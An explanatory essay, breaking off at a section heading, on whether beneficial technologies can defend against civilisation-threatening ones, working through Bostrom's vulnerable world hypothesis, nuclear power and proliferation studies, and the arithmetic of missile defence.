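# Can any technology defend against technologies that threaten civilisation?

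## The argument and the terms it needs

A civilisation-threatening technology is one whose use could kill at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or cut world output by more than half for over a decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used these thresholds to define civilisational devastation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Large nuclear arsenals are an existing example, and a pathogen built to spread and kill widely would be another. A defence is anything that reduces the expected harm from such a technology. It may prevent the technology's use, stop an attack under way, weaken the effects, or help people survive them.

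Many people who worry about dangerous technologies look to other technologies for protection. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, lists common examples: carbon removal for climate change, very fast vaccine development for biological risk, and missile shields for nuclear weapons. He finds this habit among groups that otherwise agree on little, and it makes him uneasy, mainly because it shifts power towards the people who build things. A more basic doubt is whether the protection would work.

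Nuclear fission shows why one might doubt that any technology can defend against those that threaten civilisation. Splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction made both reactors and bombs possible, and however much electricity the reactors make, they do not stop the bombs. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, recounts a dispute among engineers and strategists over whether sharing civil nuclear technology discouraged weapons programmes or fed them, but that dispute is about who builds warheads, not how to stop one. So a technology's benefits do not in themselves protect against its dangers or those of any other technology.

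Bryson (2021), a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, used the same pair to make a related point. She wrote that even if nuclear power were perfectly clean and safe, governments would still have to regulate nuclear weapons and do all they could to avoid nuclear war. She was arguing for regulation, and against the belief that beneficial projects in artificial intelligence make it less necessary to regulate the harmful ones. She was not discussing defensive technology, but her reasoning relies on the same distinction between doing good and preventing harm.

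The gap is easy to miss because benefits and dangers often have a common source. Nielsen (2023), in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, points out that relativity and quantum mechanics helped produce the transistor and many medical advances, but also the hydrogen bomb. Deep understanding of nature makes matter easier to manipulate for any purpose, and he doubts that people can have the good results without the terrible ones. Their common source explains why benefits and dangers arrive together, but it gives no reason to think that one will cancel the other.

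### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A technology defends against a threat only if its benefit acts on the steps by which the threat does its harm.
2. The benefit must act strongly enough to bring that harm down by a worthwhile amount.
3. Nobody knows which dangerous technologies people will invent next, so a general defence must also be broad: it must work against many threats, including some that do not yet exist.
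4. Most beneficial technologies fall short on at least one of these conditions.

Most beneficial technologies are therefore not general defences. Anyone who proposes one as a defence has to show how it would protect people, not just that it does good in other ways.

The requirement that a defence act on the threat is nearly true by definition, but it is useful because it makes anyone proposing a defence show how its benefit would affect the harm. A benefit that would do so is of the right kind, and which benefits qualify depends on the threat. Refrigeration does nothing to a warhead in flight, but it is part of the defence against a pandemic because it keeps many vaccines usable.

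Progress may also protect people indirectly, because richer and more inventive societies have more means of dealing with whatever goes wrong. Nielsen grew up expecting great suffering from the ozone hole, acid rain and other dangers, but saw societies respond with treaties, taxes and cheaper clean energy. The worse the threat looked, the stronger the response. But ingenuity helped only once people had turned it into something specific, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy ozone. That takes time and requires a danger that governments can act on. Nielsen doubts that this pattern of response would be enough if individuals could easily make a sufficiently powerful weapon.

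A defence can be of the right kind and still be too weak. Throughout the history of war, the advantage has passed back and forth between attack and defence. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, in *The Continuing Impact of the Nuclear Revolution*, argues that nuclear weapons shifted the balance decisively because they increased destructive force so much. A defence that stops nine-tenths of an attack may save a city from conventional bombardment, but in a large nuclear attack the remaining tenth would still destroy many cities.

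The premise about breadth applies only to a general defence. A vaccine against one disease is worth having even though it does nothing against the next disease. A claim that a technology would make civilisation safe from any future threat does require breadth, and it is much harder to support because it covers threats that nobody can yet describe or test against.

The claim that most beneficial technologies don't protect civilisation is an empirical generalisation, based more on familiar cases (washing machines, solar panels, reading glasses) than on any count. A critic could dispute the word "most". But a single beneficial technology that fails to protect is enough to show that benefit does not imply protection, which is the conclusion that matters when judging a particular proposal.

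### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The value of a general defence depends on what people are likely to invent. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people have no way to put a ball back. No human civilisation seems to have drawn a black ball, though European ships and weapons came close to being one for many of the peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball more to luck than to care.

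His main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. A bomb later turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. He supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

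Bostrom considers what Szilard and the American government might then have done. Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but he would have to tell his colleagues why they should stay silent, and each explanation would spread the secret. The government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the expelled students and professors would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, states might try to confiscate glass and batteries, with constant police raids and summary executions for people who hid them. Even in this version, which Bostrom describes as optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up electricity. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble one.

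How far the real world was from this scenario depended partly on materials. The obstacle was fissile material, not energy, since Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost something like 50,000 dollars as wholesale electricity. Nobody in 1933 could have known that this obstacle would exist.

Bostrom draws the vulnerable world hypothesis from cases like this. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. The world has limited capacity for global governance,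 so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely; many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

The threshold for devastation is high by historical standards. Bostrom notes that 15 per cent of the world's people is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression, and mostly recovered within a few years. Extinction would pass the threshold, but so would many less severe catastrophes.

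No single person has to be able to cause all of this damage. In "easy nukes", each bomb destroys one city, and devastation follows because hundreds of people would independently choose to destroy one. A weapon that is harder to make can be just as dangerous if each use does more damage. Bostrom compares two weapons that each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

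He also describes vulnerabilities that don't involve murderous individuals. Some technology might give powerful states a strong reason to attack first, as nuclear weapons would have done if neither side in the Cold War could have hidden its forces from a surprise strike. Millions of people might each gain a little from an activity whose combined effect is ruinous, as in a much worse version of global warming. An experiment that everyone involved thought safe might go catastrophically wrong. These cases are the best support for the premise about breadth, because a remedy for one often does nothing about another. For example, closer screening of laboratory staff could keep a pathogen away from someone who wants to release it, but it wouldn't stop two governments that each expect to gain by firing first.

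Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, and thinks only that nobody should be confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He treats the two as ends of a continuum and doubts that anyone could test either in the ordinary way, since they concern all the technologies that people might ever discover. The argument about defences does not need the vulnerable world hypothesis, because even in a friendly world nuclear weapons exist and reactors do not stop them. The hypothesis does make the search for a general defence more urgent.

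### How a vulnerability closes

On Bostrom's account, a vulnerability has a beginning and may have an end. In "easy nukes", it begins when somebody finds the easy method. It ends when technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage, or when people lose the ability to produce the explosions at all. If protective technology is impossible and people never lose that ability, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom concedes that protective technology may indeed be impossible for nuclear weapons, the oldest and most studied threat of this kind, though he does not argue the point there.

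A permanent vulnerability need not end in catastrophe. Bostrom distinguishes closing a vulnerability from stabilising the world against it, which means changing policing or governance so that nobody exploits it. An effective treaty could stabilise the world against a weapon that no shield can stop. He also uses "technology" broadly enough to include institutional designs and ways of organising people, so both a system of inspections and an interceptor missile can count as protective technologies. Under a narrower definition, the treaty would be an alternative to technology. The argument holds under either definition, provided that nobody credits a machine with protection that depends on an institution.

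### What it would mean to match a threat

A defence can meet the requirement of strength with less force than the threat. A virus that could kill millions reaches each person as small particles in the air, and a cheap mask that fits and filters well can keep most of them out. Even equal force may not protect anyone, since a country with a bomb as large as its enemy's cannot use it to stop the enemy's bomb from falling. People sometimes say that a defence must match the power of the threat, but the phrase is ambiguous, and these examples show that its most natural reading, equal force, is wrong.

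A state may still use its bomb for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each superpower had forces, above all missile submarines, that could survive a first strike and answer it. Deterrence counts as a defence in the sense given above if it does make an attack less likely. But it depends on the enemy's fear of the consequences, leaves cities as exposed as before, and fails against anyone in the apocalyptic residual.

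A further difficulty with the idea of matching is that a threat has no fixed amount of power for a defence to equal. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is far less dangerous in a town with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and building laws. Whether a molecule can start a pandemic likewise depends partly on how well existing immune systems respond to it. The danger depends on both the technology and its surroundings, so a defence can work by changing the surroundings.

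A better measure is the reduction in expected harm, set against the cost. Let *p* be the probability that somebody uses the threat over some period, and *H* the harm if they do. Without a defence the expected harm is *p* × *H*. A defence changes these to *p*′ and *H*′, and may bring an expected harm of its own, *D*. The reduction is then

*pH* − (*p*′*H*′ + *D*).

A hypothetical threat with a 1 per cent chance per decade of killing four billion people has an expected loss of 40 million lives per decade. Deterrence that halves the chance of use reduces that expected loss by 20 million, as does a protective mask that halves the deaths without changing the chance of use. Expected loss therefore allows prevention and protection to be compared on the same scale, and neither has to match the threat's force.

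But expected harm can obscure how likely civilisation is to be devastated. With the mask in the example, an attack still kills two billion people. That is above the threshold for devastation of 15 per cent of the world population, or 1.2 billion out of about eight billion, so civilisation is still devastated, though less severely. The deterrent makes an attack half as likely but no less terrible. Someone who cares most about keeping civilisation going should therefore consider the chance of crossing the threshold as well as the average number of deaths.

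### The five tests

The premises raise three questions about any proposed defence, and the measure of expected harm raises two more: how soon the defence will be in place, since it saves nobody before then, and what damage it might do itself.

- Kind: does the technology's benefit act on the steps by which the threat does its harm?
- Strength: does it reduce the expected harm by enough, at a cost that people can afford?
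- Breadth: would it work against many threats, including ones that nobody has yet invented?
- Timing: can an adequate version be in place before the threat becomes usable, or soon enough afterwards?
- Own danger: does the defence create risks of its own, and are they smaller than the risks it removes?

Failing each test means something different. A technology of the wrong kind is no defence against the threat, however strong it is. One that lacks breadth may still be an excellent defence against a particular weapon. A late defence can sometimes be developed sooner, which is the aim of differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Own danger is the easiest test to forget, because a technology can fail it by being too effective. The constant surveillance that might catch every would-be mass murderer could also, as Bostrom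 acknowledges, help a despotic regime protect itself from rebellion.

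## Does the benefit act on the threat? Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon harms people only at the end of a long sequence of steps. A government decides to acquire the weapon. It obtains fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and builds a device. Later somebody decides to use it, and a missile or aircraft carries it to a target. Blast, heat and fallout kill people there, and more may die afterwards because farms, hospitals and transport stop working. Nuclear power passes the test of kind if its benefit, electricity, interferes with any of these steps.

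| Step | Effect of the electricity | Other effects of a reactor programme |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to acquire a weapon | Possibly some, through prosperity or dependence on foreign fuel | May create a nuclear bureaucracy that favours a weapon |
| Obtaining fissile material | None | Produces plutonium and gives a reason to enrich uranium |
| Building the device | None | Trains physicists and engineers |
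| Deciding to use it | Possibly some, through prosperity | None |
| Delivering it | None | None |
| Blast, heat and fallout | None | Adds radioactive material if an attack damages a reactor |
| Loss of food and services | Some, where power stations and the grid survive | None |

The electricity makes no difference to most of the sequence, and a reactor programme makes fissile material easier to get. Power station fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, while weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 per cent. In his 2008 doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann points out that for a country able to enrich uranium for reactors, going on to weapons grade is not much harder. Reactors also make plutonium as they run. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the political scientist Miller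 (2017) notes that even light water reactors, by far the most common type, can produce plutonium usable in weapons, though a reprocessing plant then has to separate it from the used fuel.

After an attack, electricity could help survivors by pumping water and keeping food cold, but electricity from a wind farm would do this equally well. The historian Lindee (2024) observes in *Homegrown Nuclearity* that a reactor itself depends on the ordinary grid to run its cooling systems. Electricity also would not replace a lost harvest. *Nuclear Disarmament, Nuclear Energy, and Climate Change* (Bunn, 2019) describes modelling in which smoke from even a modest number of burning cities dims the sun worldwide and puts a billion people at risk of starvation. A later analysis from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests that little of the smoke would rise high enough to do this, and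 Bunn wants independent groups to check that result.

Electricity might still protect people by changing what governments want. When President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace at the United Nations in December 1953, he suggested that nuclear power could prevent war by making poor countries prosperous. The nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1968), in *Perspective on Nuclear Energy*, doubted that it would make them prosperous. Fuel was not the main cost of electricity, and electricity was only a fifth of the energy that Americans used. The Middle East had some of the cheapest energy in the world but very little industry. Reactors also needed much capital, which poor countries lacked. He cited an estimate that even the railways, the great innovation of the nineteenth century, had contributed less than 5 per cent of American national product in 1890.

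Even if nuclear power made a country rich, wealth might not stop it from seeking nuclear weapons. In one of Miller's statistical models, countries with substantial industrial capacity had about seven times the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. This association may not be causal, but it doesn't support the hope that development leads governments to lose interest in the bomb.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

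Atoms for Peace had several purposes besides prosperity. According to Lindee, it began as a public relations effort, when the United States was planning major new weapons tests and wanted to limit the political damage. Some of Eisenhower's advisers thought electricity alone could not justify the expense and military risk of sharing nuclear materials, but they expected the programme to bind countries to the United States as allies. Some also hoped that access to nuclear power would persuade governments not to seek nuclear weapons.

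The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a similar exchange part of international law. Most of its members renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting rules meant to detect any diversion of material. Article 4 guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. If the exchange works, civil nuclear power does act on one step in the harm, the decision to acquire a weapon, because it gives a government something to lose. The protection also requires inspectors, and suppliers who will stop deliveries to a country that cheats.

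Lindee recounts a disagreement over whether Atoms for Peace reduced the nuclear threat. Bertram Wolfe, a nuclear engineer at General Electric, concluded after 30 years that it had, by giving countries a "unique inducement" to forgo weapons. Wohlstetter thought that it was producing a "nuclear-armed crowd". He complained in 1976 that the United States had been careless in distributing plutonium and had trained nuclear engineers regardless of their political loyalties. Wolfe was describing the programme's effect on governments' motives, while Wohlstetter was mostly describing its effect on their abilities. A programme can weaken a government's desire for a bomb while making one easier to build, so the two accounts conflict only over which effect was larger.

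Wohlstetter explained in 1967 why he did not expect inspections and treaties to contain the problem. No inspection could rule out the diversion of a small percentage of the material, which might be enough for several bombs if the flow was large. Skills also moved from inspected plants to uninspected ones. India was planning a reactor at Madras outside any control arrangement, and its engineers had learned from Canadian and American reactors that were under inspection. The drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also let a country withdraw if it judged that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, which is when it would most want a weapon.

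The bargain also requires suppliers to reward the countries that keep it, but they have often failed to do so. Fuhrmann found in his dissertation that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive civil nuclear technology, and that countries that had legally committed to renouncing them were less likely to receive it. Suppliers mainly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell fuel and reactor components to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never signed the treaty, partly because it wanted a counterweight to China.

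### Megatons to Megawatts

The best evidence that nuclear power has protected people comes from a programme in which American reactors burned uranium from Russian warheads. In February 1993, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium until it was suitable for power stations, and the United States agreed to buy the diluted uranium. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, there was concern at the time that Russia's large stocks of weapons-grade uranium could fall into the wrong hands.

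The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) dates the first shipment to 1995. By September 2013, Russia had turned 475.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into 13,723 tonnes of reactor fuel material. The last shipment left St Petersburg that November and arrived in December. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) equates the programme's full 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium with about 20,000 warheads. The fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity for much of the programme's life.

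This passes the test of kind because it acted on the supply of fissile material. Most of the protection came from diluting the uranium. Diluted uranium cannot make a nuclear explosion, although an enrichment plant could in principle concentrate it again. The reactors created demand for the diluted uranium and split much of its uranium-235, which nobody can then recover. They also made some plutonium. The United States could have paid Russia to dilute the uranium and store it, but selling it to power companies presumably made the arrangement easier to sustain for 20 years.

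The programme could not remove the weapons that the two countries chose to keep. World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013) describes the uranium as "surplus" material from disarmament and military stockpiles, so Russia had already decided it could do without this material. Selling it reduced expected harm by making theft less likely and rearmament slower, but both countries still had large arsenals when the last shipment arrived.

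### Do civil programmes spread weapons or restrain them?

Individual programmes cannot settle the dispute between Wolfe and Wohlstetter, so political scientists have compared many countries over several decades. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compiled more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000, to transfer nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful use. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced threats to their security. The pattern held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He argues that this is because civil help lowers the cost of a weapon and creates a body of experts and officials who make one more feasible. He supported the statistics with short studies of India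 and Pakistan.

Miller looked only at whether a country had a power reactor, leaving out research reactors and cooperation agreements. His data cover each country in each year from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000. The chance that a country would start a weapons programme in a given year was 0.17 per cent if it had an operating reactor and 0.25 per cent if it did not. When he also counted reactors under construction, the figures were 0.51 per cent with a reactor and 0.20 per cent without one. Neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard.

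Countries with reactors differ from others in many ways, so Miller estimated nine further models, most of which accounted for either wealth and industry or political factors such as rivalries and alliances. Nuclear energy was associated with lower odds of seeking a weapon in seven models and higher odds in two, but no estimate was clearly different from zero. Among countries that did seek weapons, success rates were also similar, with four of the nine with energy programmes acquiring them, compared with three of the eight without. If North Korea, which is hard to classify, is counted among the countries with energy programmes, the rates become 50 per cent with a programme and about 29 per cent without.

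These results depend on very few events. Miller's percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in 6,198 country-years, one in a country with a reactor already running and three more in countries with a reactor under construction. He acknowledges that such small numbers limit the tests' statistical power. The results are evidence against the belief that power reactors greatly increase the spread of weapons, but the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

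Miller argues that the technical help and the political restraint roughly cancel out. A country with a nuclear energy programme buys equipment abroad and has visible sites for foreign intelligence agencies to watch. In 60 declassified American assessments of countries seeking weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15 per cent of the time if the country had an energy programme, and 52 per cent of the time if it did not. They also overestimated countries with energy programmes far more often, so their assessments of those countries were not much more accurate overall. But an overestimate still brings pressure on the government. The United States imposed sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which a country with an energy programme was seeking a weapon, and in 9 per cent of such years for other countries.

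Taiwan shows how the pressure could work. It began building power reactors in the 1970s, shortly after starting a weapons programme, and depended on American fuel. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials said they had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon provide half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, but the fuel was only part of the reason, because the United States had also threatened its security and its aid. Sweden had planned its civil programme partly as a source of plutonium for weapons, but it became subject to American conditions by using American materials.

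Elsewhere the restraint failed. France used the same reactors to generate electricity and to make plutonium for bombs, and the United States did not try to stop it with sanctions. India, Pakistan and South Africa all used civil programmes to justify building the plants that later supplied material for their weapons. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when it had other priorities. Miller concludes that restraint depends heavily on costly sanctions, or the threat of them. The United States now has less to withhold than it once did. When Miller wrote, its companies had export orders for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide.

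Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. They could gain knowledge without depending on foreign fuel. A country that does build reactors gains the knowledge too, but it also attracts attention and has more to lose. On that reading, training and research help are more dangerous than their modest size suggests, and a full power programme has little net effect as long as suppliers are willing to punish cheating.

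Some advocates of nuclear power have cited Miller as proof that reactors make a country less likely to seek weapons. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, correctly objects that his article does not support this, since Miller claims an overall effect near zero. He also reports that 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring weapons, and that 15 of these had energy programmes. Such countries could make a weapon fairly quickly if they decided to. The studies therefore suggest that weapons have spread about as much as they would have without power reactors. They do not cover the use of existing weapons.

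### Direct, indirect and compensating benefits

A direct benefit acts on a step in the harm by itself, as when a mask filters a virus out of the air. An indirect benefit gives people a reason or a means to act on a step, and protects only if they do. A compensating benefit improves life in some other way without changing the threat. Nuclear power has produced all three. Splitting uranium from dismantled warheads was a direct benefit, though it did nothing about the weapons that both countries kept. The leverage over Taiwan was an indirect benefit. The main benefit of reactors, electricity with little pollution, is compensating.

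The example therefore supports only the conclusion that a technology can bring very large benefits and still leave a threat almost untouched. A technology can sometimes help against its own dangers, as nuclear power did in the Megatons to Megawatts programme. Nuclear power could also help against climate change, because low-carbon electricity directly reduces the emissions that cause it, but it is uncertain whether there could be enough. Bunn calculates that supplying 10 to 15 per cent or more of the world's energy would require the equivalent of 1,000 to 2,000 large reactors, and more reactors would mean more material to keep out of weapons.

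People often bring up compensating benefits when someone proposes restricting a dangerous technology. Moir (2015), in *Nuclear weapons vs. nuclear energy*, criticised a group of disarmament researchers for ignoring what nuclear power does for clean air and for people without electricity. He supported their aim of reducing arsenals, but wanted them to weigh the civil uses when proposing controls on fissile material. That is a fair request, because if banning a material would cause many deaths through dirtier energy, a government should count those deaths before imposing the ban.

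But a compensating benefit changes neither the probability of a nuclear attack nor the damage from one. Take again the hypothetical threat with a 1 per cent chance per decade of killing four billion people, an expected loss of 40 million lives per decade. If a clean source of energy saved 40 million lives per decade, the expected gains and losses would be equal, but the chance of the catastrophe would still be 1 per cent per decade, or nearly 10 per cent over a century.

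Comparing the average benefit with the average loss also ignores the fact that the two are not independent. Power stations need a working grid, trained staff and factories that make spare parts, and a catastrophe on this scale could destroy all of these. Nuclear power would then stop saving lives when the survivors most needed it, and people born later would lose its benefits too.

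## Is the defence strong enough? Stopping a nuclear attack

A missile interceptor destroys a missile or warhead before it arrives, so it acts directly on one of the steps by which a nuclear weapon does harm. Missile defence therefore passes the test of kind, unlike electricity from reactors. How much it protects people depends mainly on how many warheads get through.

In the past, an air defence could win by stopping one bomber in ten, because bombers had to return many times to do decisive damage. According to Panofsky, the German air force lost about 10 per cent of its attacking aircraft on each mission in the Battle of Britain. At that rate, only about a third of a force remains after ten missions.

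### Brodie and the flying bombs

The atomic bomb took this advantage away from the defence. The American strategist Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, pointed out that ordinary explosives and incendiaries could destroy a city just as effectively. The new bomb did it in much less time. A few aircraft could now cause as much destruction as a large air force, and there would be no later raids in which the defenders could wear down the attackers.

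Elsewhere in *The Absolute Weapon*, he used the V-1, the flying bomb that Germany launched at London in 1944, to illustrate the problem. People considered the defence of London a success, although by his count some 2,300 of the bombs hit the city in 80 days. On the best day, 28 August, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 bombs that approached England, and only four reached London. If those four had been atomic bombs, he remarked, the surviving Londoners would not have thought well of the defence.

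His total may be too high for London alone. Time's *The Score for Robots*, citing a press conference by the official in charge of the defence, reports that 2,300 of the 8,000 bombs launched reached "British targets". The bombs killed 5,817 people, or two to three for each one that arrived, a rate of loss that a city can endure for 80 days.

The defence also had weeks to improve, which a city under nuclear attack would not have. In the first 24 hours of heavy attack in June, 144 flying bombs crossed the coast and the defenders brought down only 33, according to an official despatch in The Gazette, the British government's journal of record. Ten weeks later, on the day Brodie cites as their best, they stopped 96 per cent.

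Brodie concluded that a city's defence against atomic bombs was effective only if it stopped every bomb. A whole country can absorb more bombs than one city, so he set a lower standard for it, but this was still far higher than the standard for ordinary bombing. Fleet Admiral Chester Nimitz had said in October 1945 that people had always devised a defence against every weapon, but Brodie saw little in military history or the technology of the time to suggest that they could stop every atomic missile.

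### The arithmetic of leakage

Leakage is the share of an attack that gets past the defence. Suppose an attacker sends *N* warheads and the defence has a probability *p* of destroying each one, independently of the others. (Here *p* is the chance of interception, not the chance of an attack.) The leakage is then 1 − *p* on average, and the expected number of warheads that arrive is

*N*(1 − *p*).

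The defence has to succeed *N* times in a row to stop every weapon. The chance of that is *p*<sup>*N*</sup>.

If a defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 warheads, five will get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 100, the chance of stopping each one must be the hundredth root of 0.9, or about 99.9 per cent.

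| Chance of stopping each warhead | 10 sent: expected to arrive | 10 sent: chance that none arrives | 100 sent: expected to arrive | 100 sent: chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Whether 95 per cent is enough depends on the size of the attack and on what people want from the defence. A single warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). If 100 warheads could each kill that many, a shield that stopped 95 of them would save about 95 million lives, but the remaining five million or so deaths would still make the attack one of the worst disasters in history.

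A shield that stops 95 per cent of nuclear weapons lets more through when the attack is larger. The United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. If one side had fired 10,000 of them, such a shield would have let 500 through. The same defence can therefore be strong enough against a small arsenal and far too weak against a large one.

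Engineers would find it hard to show that a defence met the necessary standard. To be 95 per cent confident that an interceptor fails no more than once in a thousand attempts, they would need about 3,000 successful tests in a row. They would need 59 in a row to show, with the same confidence, that it succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. The tests would also have to resemble a real attack, including any tricks the attacker had prepared.

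### Second shots and shared failures

A defender could make up for imperfect interceptors by firing several at each warhead. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, independently of the others, two would stop 96 per cent of warheads, three would stop 99.2 per cent and four would stop 99.84 per cent.

But shots often fail for the same reason. All the interceptors may rely on one radar, one piece of software or one method of telling a warhead from a decoy. Suppose that in one attack in ten the attacker's decoys fool the sensors that guide every interceptor. The chance of stopping a given warhead can never exceed 90 per cent, however many interceptors the defender fires. Four shots give 89.9 per cent instead of 99.84 per cent, and a fifth adds almost nothing.

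A shared failure also makes the defence's average success rate misleading, because it would stop nearly everything in nine attacks out of ten and nothing in the tenth. Leaders who had seen it succeed several times might trust it too much.

Similar reasoning applies to a defence in layers, the plan behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan announced in 1983. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026), which favours missile defence, says the shield was meant to attack missiles at successive stages of flight and make them "impotent and obsolete". Three layers that each stopped 80 per cent of the missiles reaching them would together stop 99.2 per cent, but only if missiles that got past one layer were no more likely to get past the next. The United States fell far short of the goal, and the Heritage Foundation notes that the country still has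 no system that can attack a missile while its engines are burning.

### Decoys and saturation

An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, and each stage of the flight poses a different problem for the defence. During the boost phase, the three to five minutes when the engines burn, the missile is bright and hard to imitate. But an interceptor must be close by to reach it in time, and someone must decide almost immediately whether to fire.

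The midcourse phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes and allows more time to aim. The warhead is coasting through space, where there is no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones. A balloon therefore follows the same path as a warhead, and an attacker can release many light decoys, some warmed or made to wobble like a warhead. Panofsky also describes putting the warhead itself inside a balloon so that it resembles the decoys. The defender then has to shoot at every object or guess which one is the warhead.

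Air resistance strips away the light decoys when they re-enter the atmosphere with the warheads. That leaves less than a minute to intercept the warheads, so an interceptor can protect only a small area around its base. Covering a whole country would take a great many bases.

An attacker can also overwhelm the defence by sending more targets than it has interceptors. If a country has 100 interceptors that each work 95 per cent of the time, and the enemy sends 150 warheads, the country can expect to destroy 95 and be hit by 55, including 50 that it had no interceptors left to fire at. Decoys have the same effect if the defender fires interceptors at them, and they cost much less than warheads.

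Finally, the attacker can avoid the missile shield. Panofsky noted that a nuclear weapon could instead be delivered by aircraft or low-flying cruise missile, brought into harbour on a ship, or smuggled across a land border. He thought a small hostile state was unlikely to choose long-range missiles, because they are expensive and their origin is unmistakable.

### The cost of keeping up

An attacker can respond to a new missile defence by building more missiles. The cost-exchange ratio measures which side has the cost advantage if that happens. It is the cost of stopping one more unit of attack divided by the cost of adding that unit. If an extra warhead costs 10 million dollars and the defender needs four interceptors at 10 million dollars each to stop it, the ratio is four, so the defender must spend four dollars to offset each dollar the attacker adds.

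Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, made this idea a condition for building the shield. In 1985 he said that the United States should deploy strategic defences only if they worked, could survive a direct attack, and were cost-effective at the margin. The last criterion meant that adding defence had to be cheaper than adding the offence needed to overcome it. Otherwise the Soviet Union would have good reason to build more missiles, and both countries would end up poorer and no safer. The defences had to survive a direct attack because an attacker could begin by destroying a radar or satellite on which the whole system depended.

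Panofsky thought that every known defence against nuclear missiles had an unfavourable ratio. Putting interceptors in orbit makes the ratio worse, because they cannot stay above a launch site and most are out of reach when a missile takes off. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* explains that even a defence against four North Korean missiles launched together would need a large constellation for this reason. If only one interceptor in 200 were within reach at any moment, each missile added to a simultaneous launch would require about 200 more interceptors in orbit.

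A defence can be worth building despite a bad ratio, because a city is worth far more than the missile that threatens it, and an enemy may be unable or unwilling to build more missiles. Panofsky accepted that a poor state such as North Korea might not be able to afford to respond. The ratio matters most against a rich adversary determined to keep its ability to retaliate.

#### What happens when both sides spend more

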